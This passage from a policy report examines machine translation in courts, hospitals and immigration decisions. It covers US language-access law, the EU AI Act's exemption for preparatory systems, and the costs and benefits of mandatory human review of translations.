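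Much of the memo is a legal argument that language is not the same as national origin and that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. It treats *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) as having overruled *Lau v. Nichols*, a 1974 Supreme Court decision that required language assistance in federally funded programmes. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025) disputes this, on the grounds that *Sandoval* decided only that people cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI and did not deal with language access.

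The order and the memo apply only to federal agencies and don't change the duties of organizations that receive federal money, according to the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*. However, in July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its 2011 guidance to recipients of its funds (American Immigration Lawyers Association, *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance*, 2026).

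### Is translation only preparation?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems mainly by their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping authorities examine asylum applications and assess the reliability of the evidence. Once the duties for such systems apply, suppliers will have to manage risks, build in automatic logging and ensure an appropriate level of accuracy. Authorities will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

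Article 6 exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares for an assessment that a person will make. Recital 53, in the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the translation of initial documents as an example. The reasoning is that the output of a preparatory task has very little effect on the assessment that follows.

Although the Afghan woman's case was American, it is a good test of this reasoning. The translation came before the judge's assessment, and a person made the decision. But the judge assessed the English text, so the wrong pronoun became part of the evidence. Recital 53 also mentions software that indexes and searches files. Officials who suspect an indexing mistake can check by opening the file, but they can't check a translation from Pashto by reading the original unless they know the language.

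A lawyer could argue that the exemption would not cover this translation. Article 6 refers to systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, recitals are not binding, and "initial documents" might mean only the papers an office uses to sort cases. But the supplier makes the first assessment of whether its system is exempt, long before anyone knows which sentence will decide a case. An office can also use the same program both to sort files and to translate the text on which it bases a refusal.

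A more sensible rule would treat a translation as preparatory only until an official relies on it against someone, and would require a bilingual person to check it at that point.

### Suppliers' warnings and the British survey

Suppliers' warnings usually leave users to decide whether a translation is good enough. The US immigration agency recommended Google's service to officers despite the company's warning, and the judge in Kansas did not accept Google's mistake as an excuse for the search.

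Leaving the decision to users is mostly fair, because Google cannot know whether someone is translating a menu or a request to search a car. But a general warning helps only if the institution acts on it, and the driver or patient may never see the warning.

Slate reported that some companies had stopped selling machine translation for direct use and always required a person to edit the output. Others, such as Unbabel, automatically sent translations that their software rated as poor to professional editors. The second approach is cheaper, but a fluent translation with a missing "not" may never reach an editor.

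The 2025 budget office memo encourages agencies to document a system's known limitations and intended use, and to keep testing it in real conditions. Besides a warning, a machine translation contract could require error rates for each language and notice before the supplier changes the model.

In 2020, none of the 68 British public bodies in CommSOFT's survey had a policy on consumer translation tools. Neil Coulson, CommSOFT's founder, told Slate that police forces and border agencies "give these consumer gadgets a go" because nobody tells them that machine translation isn't real translation. The survey shows that large institutions could go for years without deciding when staff should use a tool already on their phones, but it is more than six years old and can't show what those bodies do now.

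### The case for and against mandatory review

Supporters of mandatory review point out that neither the patient nor the doctor can usually check the translation. Competition between suppliers doesn't solve this, because customers can't tell which product is more accurate. A legal duty requires someone to check the translation before an error can cause harm.

The main objection is that some people will get no translation while they wait for a reviewer. Michael Boyce, a former director of the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, told Nextgov that not using a machine translation tool creates "other types of downside risks". He also warned against switching it on and assuming everything is perfect. The Census Bureau estimates that more than 8% of people in the United States have limited English.

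A simple calculation shows when an unreviewed leaflet is better than none. Let *p* be the share of leaflets that contain a harmful error, *G* the average benefit of a good leaflet, and *H* the average damage from a harmful one. Unreviewed leaflets do more good than harm on average if

H / G < (1 − p) / p

The hospital studies give rough values for *p*. At the 14% implied by the 2019 results for Spanish, unreviewed leaflets are worthwhile if a harmful one does less than about six times as much harm as a good one does good. At the 41% implied for Chinese, the limit is about 1.4. If the share has since fallen to 6%, the limit rises to nearly 16. For Somali, 97% of the documents in Seattle had an error that mattered, which puts the limit at about 0.03, so almost any harm would outweigh the benefit. These studies counted errors differently and measured potential harm, so the differences between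 languages are more reliable than the exact limits.

The health rule requires the same review for Spanish as for Somali, despite these differences. A rule based on tested error rates would let more Spanish speakers take home something they can read. But it would be harder to enforce, because a hospital would have to repeat the tests after each software update and might overlook patients who speak a dialect.

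Reviewers may be easier to provide than the objection implies. Brewster and colleagues' editors averaged 7.1 minutes per text. At that rate, a hospital that issued 200 short discharge instructions a day would need about 24 hours of editing, or three people working eight-hour shifts. If the instructions were evenly divided among ten languages, each language would need less than two and a half hours a day. Those hours would be scattered across the day and night, but hospitals could share on-call reviewers, much as they already use telephone interpreters.

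The objection is also much stronger for hospitals than for police. A discharge leaflet benefits the patient, so she may be worse off if she has to wait for it. A translated request for a search benefits the officer, who can find an interpreter, use a printed form or let the driver go. If no reviewer is available before an arrest or a refusal of asylum, the authority can usually wait. Waiting harms an applicant in detention, but the authority can reduce that harm by releasing them or having only the disputed sentence checked.
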